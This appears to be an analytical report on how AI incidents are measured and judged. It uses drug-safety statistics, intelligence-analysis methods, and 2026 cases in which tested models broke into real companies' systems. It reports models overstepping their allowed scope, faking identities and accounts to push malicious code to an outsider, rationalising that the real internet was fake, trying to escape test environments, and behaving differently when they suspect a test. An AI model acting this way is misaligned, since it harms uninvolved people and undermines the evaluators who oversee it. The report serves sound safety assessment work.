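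New laws can also raise report counts. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes a rise in German reports between 2017 and 2018 mostly to new rules that required companies to pass on reports of non-serious side effects. Official counts of AI incidents could rise in the same way when New York's reporting requirement begins in 2027, even if AI systems fail no more often.

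### Correcting for reporting delay

Reports about the most recent period are always incomplete, which can make a failure seem to be declining. If reporting delays have been stable, an assessor can estimate what share of incidents usually becomes public within a given time, and divide the current count by that share. Suppose 40% of incidents become public within three months. If the database lists 12 incidents from the latest quarter, the estimated total is 12/0.4, or 30.

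This estimate is rough because, with a true reporting share of 40%, anything from about 19 to 47 incidents could plausibly have produced 12 reports. When a developer searches its logs after a rival's disclosure, it shortens the reporting delay, and an assessor who still uses the old share would overestimate the total. The correction also cannot account for incidents that never become public.

A simpler option is to leave out the most recent months. The software for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* can do this with a buffer of three months. That may be too short, since the typical delay in *Whose Risks Count?* was 117 days. A longer buffer would make the comparison fairer, but the answer might come too late to be useful for a model that its developer replaces after six months.

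### Attempts to use these methods for AI

The closest attempt to adapt drug-safety methods to AI is probably a statistical test from Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. It looks for groups of people whom a system harms unusually often, using only voluntary reports and the make-up of the system's users. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but send in 17.5% of the reports, or 1.75 times their share. The analyst has to assume a limit on how much more readily teenagers report harm. If their number of reports per harmful event is at most 1.25 times the average, their risk of harm is at least

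1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average

This replaces the unknown reporting chance with a limit on how much it differs between groups. The conclusion depends on that limit being right. If news about teenagers and chatbots made parents so likely to report that the limit had to be twice the average, the same figures would show only that the risk was at least 0.875 times the average, which is no evidence of extra harm.

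The test also works for reports that arrive one at a time. An analyst who runs an ordinary significance test after every new report will raise too many false alarms, because each test adds another chance of error. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which allow for repeated testing, and correct for testing many groups at once. In vaccine and mortgage data, their method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data originally used to find them.

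They explicitly excluded public catalogues of AI accidents from their framework. The method requires reports about one system and a known population of users. The AI Incident Database collects notable failures of many systems, and developers seldom publish who uses each system.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most resulted from how people used the systems, including malicious use, and harmed people other than the user. They warn that reporting bias may obscure how common each harm is. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they classified the incident by its worst plausible outcome, which is another reason not to treat the share of incidents in each category as a measurement of actual harm.

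No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied disproportionality analysis to a public collection of AI incidents. One obstacle is that these collections are small. The FDA's database held more than seven million reports in 2014, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Dividing those incidents among hundreds of products and dozens of kinds of failure would leave most combinations of product and failure with one case or none.

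Lack of exposure data is a more general obstacle. The classification framework declined to classify three of its five cases for lack of usable figures:

- For cyberattacks on large financial firms, nobody knows how many attacks fail. Data from the telecommunications company Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on breaches, showed those at large firms falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, probably because different organisations contributed data each year.
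- For wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, the public record contains only a few cases a year, and nobody systematically counts the searches by state and local police, who make most of them.
- For investment scams that use deepfakes, there is no count of the people whom scammers approached. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official or consumer body.

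Deliberate misuse is especially hard to measure because attackers hide their failed attempts. For accidental failures, developers could supply much of the missing data from their own logs. To check the self-harm estimates, for instance, each company would need to publish how many relevant conversations its chatbot had and what share went badly, measured the same way in both years. As of May 2026, Google had not said what share of Gemini's users have such conversations, although Gemini was the second most used chatbot.

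## Case reports from 2026: first accounts, wider searches and re-run tests

Investigators can learn why an AI system failed, and how often it would fail again in the same situation, by studying one incident closely. Pooled counts rarely show either. But a single vivid case is also easy to misjudge. The year before the break-ins of July 2026, a group at the UK institute AISI warned that research on dangerous AI behaviour relied too much on such cases.

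### The objection to anecdotes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers recorded combinations like this without working out how often apt ones would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Funders abandoned the field after he published his findings.

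Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in research on AI. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 claimed to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

They also criticised studies that lacked adequate control conditions. For example, experimenters might tell a model to solve as many problems as it can, then tell it to shut down, and find that it sometimes keeps working. A control could give the model conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend. If it wavers as often about desserts, the first result shows how models handle conflicting instructions and is no evidence that they resist being switched off (in Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio of about 1).

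Summerfield and colleagues did not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they acknowledged that some of the studies already had good controls. The comparison with apes is also limited. Although an anecdote can't establish how often something happens, it can disprove a claim that it never happens, and safety assessments sometimes depend on such claims. One of the criticisms doesn't apply to the break-ins, since nobody had written a story to tempt the models into attacking a real company, but the break-ins are still a handful of cases from an unknown number of opportunities.

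### Two searches and no clean denominator

According to Forkast, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three incidents that it announced a week later. It found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluation group METR.

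Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The first search found six runs, a rate of about one in 23,500. The rate fell about 3,000-fold between July and September because the wider search added training tasks, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subordinate agents. Most of these probably gave the model no reason or no opportunity to attack an outside company, so the lower rate is not evidence that Anthropic's models became safer.

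The first total comes closer to measuring exposure, because it covered cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. But it left out some of those evaluations and combined very different situations. In two of the four incidents, the model's assigned target had stopped working, and in a third, the model had spent most of the session failing to find what it was looking for. The most useful denominator might therefore be the number of runs in which a model had both an open connection and a task it could not complete. Neither total counts those runs separately, and the failure rate among them could be high.

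The wider search is better evidence that few similar incidents remain undiscovered. It found all four known incidents again. A search that caught only half of such cases would do this one time in 16. However, all four took place in tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may be worse at finding different kinds of incident. The false police tip had happened by then, but Anthropic found it only after publishing the results of this search. Either the search did not cover that run, it missed the tip, or Anthropic had judged the tip less severe.

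### How the first reading changed

In July, Anthropic took a mild view of the models' attacks on real systems, blaming operations more than the models' alignment (how reliably they act as their developers intend). It based this view on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In that reasoning, the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake.

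By 31 August, Anthropic's preliminary view was that two alignment failures had contributed: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also blamed the design of the tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, and in one case a fictional target had the same name as a real website. The next day, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", because the disclosures had made the company less certain. The full reassessment followed on 9 September.

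The reassessment drew mainly on tests of whether the models' stated belief was credible. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had seen during its incident, without its original context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly read only about 1% of them that way during the incident.

That gap probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had not read the instruction saying there was no internet access, and that instruction gave the original model a fair reason to start out believing it was in a simulation. Another result is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers soon after it settled on its plan, and in almost none by the time it carried the plan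 out. Evidence that the internet was real had accumulated in the meantime, so these acknowledgements should have become more common. The model also admitted possible harm about twice as often when researchers told it that the operators would not read the answer (27% against 13%).

The July reading gave the failure too little weight because it relied too heavily on the model's statements. A model would write that it was in a simulation whether it sincerely believed so or was rationalising in order to finish its task, so the statement does little to separate the two explanations and could not justify preferring the milder one. Summerfield and colleagues, who were worried about exaggerated claims of danger, had warned against equating a chain of thought with what a model really believes. In July, the same mistake led to a verdict that was too reassuring.

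Anthropic cannot fairly be blamed for not knowing in July what its experiments showed in September. But AISI, which had just found a similar incident in its own tests, avoided the mistake without those experiments. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI said in its first account, on 4 August, that it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. AISI also accepted some responsibility, and The Record quotes it as saying that its own "evaluation design choices" had enabled the incident "to some degree". This was easier for AISI, which had not trained the model, but it shows that an assessor could have left the matter open at the time.

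Anthropic had paused its evaluations a week before it published its mild reading of the incidents, so that reading did not delay its response. The reading was also partly right. The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

Outside reviewers had little chance to correct Anthropic's judgement at first. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, based solely on Anthropic's August report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. A separate agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff so that it can investigate the four incidents itself.

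Anthropic had a much less striking warning before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, only one of them on a few tasks designed to teach it to stop at a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. A small drop in a noisy score is weak evidence, so giving it little weight was defensible. But Anthropic could have repeated the comparison until it knew whether the drop was real, and it ran follow-up experiments on those tasks only later.

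### Re-running part of an incident

Investigators can't tell whether an outcome was typical by reading the transcript more closely. In the simplest kind of re-run test, called *resampling*, they copy the transcript up to a chosen moment and let the model continue from there many times. Another AI model simulates the outside world's responses, so nothing real is at risk.

Resampling made one of the more reassuring details in Anthropic's incidents less reassuring. An internal research model had broken into a third party's system, recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, since it would have had many more chances to do so. But an assessor who read only the original transcript would have overestimated how consistently the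 model showed restraint.

Investigators learn more when they also change one detail. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it correctly recognised as real. The table shows how often the model acted against the company's site after researchers edited what it had seen.

| Change to the transcript | Acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added a record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
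| Added a banner on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| Added a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no difference, but signs that the attack was unauthorised did. Most of the activity that remained after the banner was reading pages or user data without changing anything.

Mythos 5 responded differently. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. A blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated alternative. The two incidents look alike in a database and began with the same kind of open connection, but they call for different remedies. Clear limits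 on what was authorised might have been enough for Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 would have needed more than better clues that the internet was real.

Mythos 5 itself showed something like a recency effect. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it contributed to the biased reasoning.

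These experiments supply the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, but they have two weaknesses. A resampled model continues from the earlier transcript, so some of its misbehaviour may just carry on what was already there. AI graders also classified most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions, such as the fall from 69% to 0%, than in any single percentage, such as the 69% itself.

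### Rebuilding the whole scenario

Investigators can instead rebuild the situation and run the model from the start, without a prior transcript. Anthropic had an automated auditor create hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and ran them on a realistic simulated internet. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

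The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Nobody knows how often the conditions behind them, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in ordinary use, so an assessor can't multiply the 82% by the number of Mythos 5 users to predict how many people will be harmed.

The models were also right that the internet was fake. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had treated some part of its environment as unreal. In 76% of Mythos 5's runs of this kind, it treated the whole environment as unreal. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but concluded that the people it met were bots or actors. If the auditor's messages gave the simulation away, the inference was justified and the action less alarming. But Mythos 5 had also concluded that the real internet was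 fake, so its belief that it was in a test excuses the action less than it would if models could reliably tell tests from reality.

How reassuring the newer models look depends on which older model they are compared with. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, the model that had made the news. But they took severely harmful actions more often than two older models that Anthropic put through the same test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which did so in 21% and 22% of runs. Some of that difference could be chance, and Anthropic is wary of ranking its models too precisely on this test. Still, the result can fairly be described as either "much better than Mythos 5" or "no better than the models before it", and a reader who remembers only the famous failure will probably think of the first description.

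Anthropic's own summary may show a similar effect. The company wrote that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every scenario it rebuilt. That was clearly true in the hacking exercise. But in the scenario about escaping from a test environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, and in the one based on the attack on Hugging Face, no production model did anything wrong. The summary generalizes the hacking result to these scenarios, perhaps through simple oversight.

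Earlier models also showed the biased reasoning. Anthropic scored its models on 12 scenarios designed to bring it out, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and production models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Anthropic had not been tracking the problem closely before the incidents. A striking failure drew attention to a fault that had been present, and possibly worse, for several generations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2, but the comparison may favor them somewhat because Anthropic built the scenarios from situations in which Mythos 5 and other production models were known to fail.

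### The UK institute's incident and tests

The total number of runs is clearer for the incident that AISI reported on 4 August. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two simulated networks, and it knew which runs had internet access because it had configured that access itself. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused the code.

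According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%), while the other six models did so in only one of their 79 runs. The rate for Mythos 5 applies to difficult hacking exercises with internet access and without the usual safeguards, a narrow but clearly defined setting.

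AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of this incident on 23 October. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran the worst case after editing the summary the model was working from. When a model works for a very long time, software periodically condenses its history into such a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications, which made it increasingly clear that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

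After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one blunt line stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The difference may be that Anthropic placed the line immediately before the decision.

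Most of the other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their behaviour, but its size depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm real people, six of the seven models sometimes attacked despite saying that it would. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it isn't evidence that the maintainer was simulated. The bad arguments all favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, because random mistakes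 would have pointed both ways. They had to compile many answers to see this pattern, since a bad argument in one transcript could be an ordinary error.

They then tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios, in which a model had to solve a hacking challenge and could attack an uninvolved third party to make progress. The table compares the results with Anthropic's for the four models in both tests.

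| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the other models in both tests, which is good evidence that its incidents were not flukes. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was about two and a half times less likely than Mythos 5 to misbehave in Anthropic's test, but 200 times less likely in AISI's. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including earlier steps such as faking an identity, while AISI's figure covers only the final stage of an attack. The auditors and scenarios also differed. An assessor who had seen only AISI's test could reasonably think the problem was nearly fixed in Mythos 5.1, while one who had seen only Anthropic's could reasonably think the model was still quite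 dangerous.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% in AISI's test, but identical scores can reflect different reasoning. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its score gives little assurance about what it would do if attacking were easier.

### Why the newer models did better

Anthropic's and AISI's published positions on why the newer models behaved better look closer than XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) suggests. The article reports that the two disagree, and gives the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues do not deny that training helped, but say they cannot confidently credit it because the newer Claude models also recognised much more often that their alignment was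 being tested. In September, Anthropic offered better training as a hypothesis with some evidence behind it, and was cautious about how far its simulations apply to the real world.

Test results can be too pessimistic if a model attacks the outside world because it believes that world is fake, or too optimistic if the model behaves unusually well because it suspects its conduct is being checked. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs.

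Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. It would then have to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs to explain the fall in AISI's attack rate from 60% to 0.3%, and in about 60% of runs to explain the fall in Anthropic's from 82% to 33%.

Anthropic has measured evaluation awareness in its routine audits by examining the model's internal activity. The figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by the LessWrong user cheema (2026). In 35% of the audits of Mythos 5.1, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. That share would be too small to explain either fall on its own, but the audits used other scenarios, and hacking exercises may be easier to recognise as tests. The share rose to 43% for Mythos 5.2, and cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly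 estimating how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The best evidence for training comes from an experiment in which Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with a wider set of alignment tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on the scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Both started from the same half-trained model, so this comparison is much fairer than one between models released months apart. It still can't rule out that the extra tasks partly taught the model to recognise when it was being tested. Researchers could check whether the improvement holds in scenarios that neither version identifies as a test.

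Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. They note that OpenAI found models expressing this belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, even though the work was real.

### Testing for the last failure

Anthropic has made its three rebuilt scenarios a standard part of testing before release. This was reasonable because its earlier tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. But a company that keeps adding tests for its latest failure may become very good at preventing that failure without getting much better at anticipating others, much as the residents of flood plains worried only about losses the size of their most recent floods.

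So far, the new tests have found more than repeats of the original incidents. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute ran its scenarios on another developer's model before release. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models, and the later report puts its rate at 32%. The result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model said that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Anthropic changed the setting of its scenarios about escaping a test environment from hacking exercises to ordinary software and data work. Mythos 5 still tried to escape in more than half of the runs, so the tests had found a general tendency.

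The searches also show signs of a narrower focus. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour like that in its incident. Anthropic's very large search looked first for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a failure that needed no connection, such as quietly falsifying a result. The false police tip involved the internet, but it arose in a task about browsing web pages, which is not an obvious place to look after a series of hacking incidents.

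A test for a famous failure also tends to become less informative over time, because developers train against the behaviour, descriptions of the scenario spread, and models get better at recognising it. Mythos 5.1's good result in AISI's scenarios would be more reassuring if the incident behind them had never been published. Keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly would help. Having outsiders test models with scenarios they choose themselves would also help, but eWeek reports that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release.

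Anthropic seems aware that recent incidents can narrow attention. It has warned that future incidents may involve different behaviour and causes. It is also extending its evaluations to runs of thousands of steps and to groups of agents working together, although each of its own four incidents involved a single agent. To judge whether attention has narrowed overall, an assessor would need to know which other tests lost staff or computing time to the new ones.

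## Trials of methods for weighing evidence

Anthropic's first account of its break-ins relied heavily on what the models had written, which fitted more than one explanation. Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when a foreign leader makes a public statement, and the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised a method to help them. Psychologists have since tested the method several times, with mostly disappointing results, but one part looks useful for judging AI failures.

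### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) republishes articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he argues that analysts usually pick the explanation they find most likely, check that the evidence fits it, and stop. They often don't notice that most of that evidence also fits other explanations.

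In Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the analyst first lists every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who hold different views. The analyst then lists the evidence, including assumptions and things that should have happened but didn't. Next, the analyst draws a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. An item that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them, so it goes on a separate list.

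The explanation inconsistent with the fewest items of evidence is probably the best. Before reporting it, the analyst checks how far it depends on a few items that might be wrong. Finally, the analyst names future events that would suggest things are taking a different course.

Heuer's own example is the question of whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. He gives no diagnostic value to Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question, because Saddam might promise not to retaliate and then do so, or threaten to retaliate and then not do so. Heuer also warns against ruling out deception just because nobody has found evidence of it, since a well-planned deception leaves little evidence.

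### A worked example

Suppose a model under test has attacked a real company, and an assessor is considering three explanations. The model may have sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, and would otherwise have stopped. It may have pursued its task without caring much whether the target was real. Or it may have had a hidden goal. Heuer suggests that analysts can use probabilities instead of simple marks, so each figure in the table is an illustrative probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true.

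| Evidence | Misplaced belief | Recklessness | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote that its target was a simulation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Every step it took served its assigned task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| In a re-run with clear proof that the target was real, it attacked anyway | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the assessor starts with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, Bayes' rule gives these results as the evidence accumulates:

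| | Misplaced belief | Recklessness | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| After the model's statement | 48% | 43% | 9% |
| After checking its steps | 51% | 45% | 3% |
| After the re-run | 13% | 81% | 6% |

The model's statement has almost no effect on the probabilities, but the re-run changes which explanation is most likely. If the model had stopped, the re-run would also have been informative, raising the probability of a misplaced belief to about 76%.

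With Heuer's simpler marks, the assessor would record one inconsistency against a misplaced belief (the re-run) and one against a hidden goal (the steps that all served the task). The two explanations would tie, even though one is about twice as likely as the other according to the calculation. Heuer accepts that counting inconsistencies gives only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than the rest.

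The conclusion depends mainly on the 0.1 probability that a sincerely mistaken model would ignore the proof. If that probability were 0.4, the final probability of a misplaced belief would be 37% instead of 13%. The assessor should therefore spend time on that estimate and very little on the model's statement. The re-run also can't distinguish recklessness from a hidden goal. Giving the model the answer to its task just before it reaches the target would be a better test for that, because a reckless model would then have no reason to attack.

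Real explanations may overlap more than these do. The motivated reasoning that Anthropic came to suspect in its models would fall between the first two columns.

### What the trials found

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half had to use ACH, after half a day's training in it, while the others worked however they liked. All had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as having a job, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

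| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence was diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Neither group did much better than guessing, which would have produced about six right answers in each. ACH includes no instructions for using base rates, which were important here. On the trial's figures, the 12 traits fitted the Acanda tribe about as well as the Conda, but the Conda was the better answer because that tribe was six times as large.

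Only five of the trained analysts followed Heuer's advice to rely solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 also counted supporting evidence. Dhami and colleagues think those 19 had the better strategy, because ignoring supporting evidence wastes information.

ACH helped the analysts recognise informative evidence. When both groups rated how useful each trait was, the trained group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the traits' calculated value, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But the trained analysts who rated the traits best did not give noticeably more accurate probabilities. They seem to have identified the right evidence and then combined it badly.

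The trial gave participants every explanation and all the evidence, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. This may be the method's main benefit after an AI failure, when assessors must come up with explanations themselves. Dhami and colleagues respond to doubts about realism by arguing that ACH should do better on a tidy problem than on a messy one. That is plausible for weighing evidence but less so for generating explanations.

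Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates whether graffiti in six cases was the work of a gang member or a street artist. Participants had to rely on vague phrases such as "highly likely" and on informants of varying reliability. The cases had no right answers, so the researchers tested whether people's judgements were consistent with each other and with the rules of probability. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) gave no advantage on these measures. Its users also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither explanation as if it favoured one.

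Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so more when the overlap was easier to see. An assessor could make the same mistake by giving each of sixteen articles about one break-in its own row in an ACH matrix.

Another experiment they cite found that ACH did not significantly reduce serial-position effects such as recency, in which the order of the evidence affects the conclusion. This is only weak evidence that ACH doesn't help, because the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. A table might be expected to help, since it keeps old and new evidence in view together.

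Some trials may have had little bias for ACH to remove. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either an introduction to ACH or general information about biases. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and they did not differ in how likely they thought he was to be guilty. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the ACH table. Dhami and colleagues mention an older study of 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among novices but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with.

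Overall, the experiments give assessors little reason to adopt the whole method. Mandel took part in several of them, so trials by other teams would be valuable, especially ones where people must find the explanations themselves.

### Stating likelihoods

The tribe trial suggests that analysts should still compare each item of evidence with every explanation, as Heuer proposed, but should state likelihoods and combine them with Bayes' rule instead of counting inconsistencies. Some organisations do part of this. Dhami and colleagues note that analysts following a British defence intelligence manual score how likely each item would be under each explanation, but then add the scores, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods.

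Training in Bayesian reasoning has had better results than ACH, at least on one measure. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, intelligence analysts judged the probabilities of two alternatives in each of eight problems and then chose between them. Before training, 53% always chose the alternative they had judged more probable. After brief training with tree diagrams that divide a group of cases into smaller and smaller counts, 83% did. Their choices became more consistent with their stated probabilities, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate.

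Stating likelihoods can also reveal when people have changed their minds too little. Before showing participants the graffiti cases, Karvetski and Mandel asked them what probability they attached to each vague phrase and informant grade. The researchers then used these answers to calculate what each participant should conclude. On the whole, participants changed their views less than their own answers implied. If AI assessors behave the same way, writing down likelihoods would sometimes make them more alarmed by a new failure.

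The analysts in the tribe trial gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to 154% on average without ACH and 177% with it, when the total should have been 100%. Adjusting each analyst's answers as little as possible to make them add up to 100% also reduced the average error, by 35%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so the adjustment subtracts five points from each.

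These methods don't help if the likelihoods are wrong, and for AI failures the likelihoods are often guesses. Tests that re-run a failure, such as Anthropic's replays of Claude Opus 4.7's attack, can replace some of these guesses with measurements.

### Judging separately, then pooling

Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 61% below its original level. Most of the improvement came from combining the first two or three analysts' answers. Averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much by pulling extreme values towards the middle, so the smaller error doesn't show that the group was wise. But unlike averaging random numbers, averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately.

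The analysts all worked alone, so their results don't show how discussion would have changed their judgments. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found much less bias when people worked alone or in groups with mixed views. It had only nine teams of three students, according to Dhami and colleagues, so this is suggestive at best. Still, it takes little effort for each assessor to fill in the table before the team meets, and doing so could keep the first person to speak from setting everyone else's numbers.

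Averaging people's judgments helps only if they make different mistakes. In one experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people judged the same hypotheses before and after using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Their averaged answers were more accurate before using ACH than after, and the difference grew with the size of the group. ACH may have led people to make similar errors, which averaging cannot remove.

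Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the answers, and then revise their own, for a panel of AI models. The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions, it was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The panel tended to be more accurate when its members agreed, but 50 copies of one model probably share most of their blind spots.

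### Deciding in advance what would change the decision

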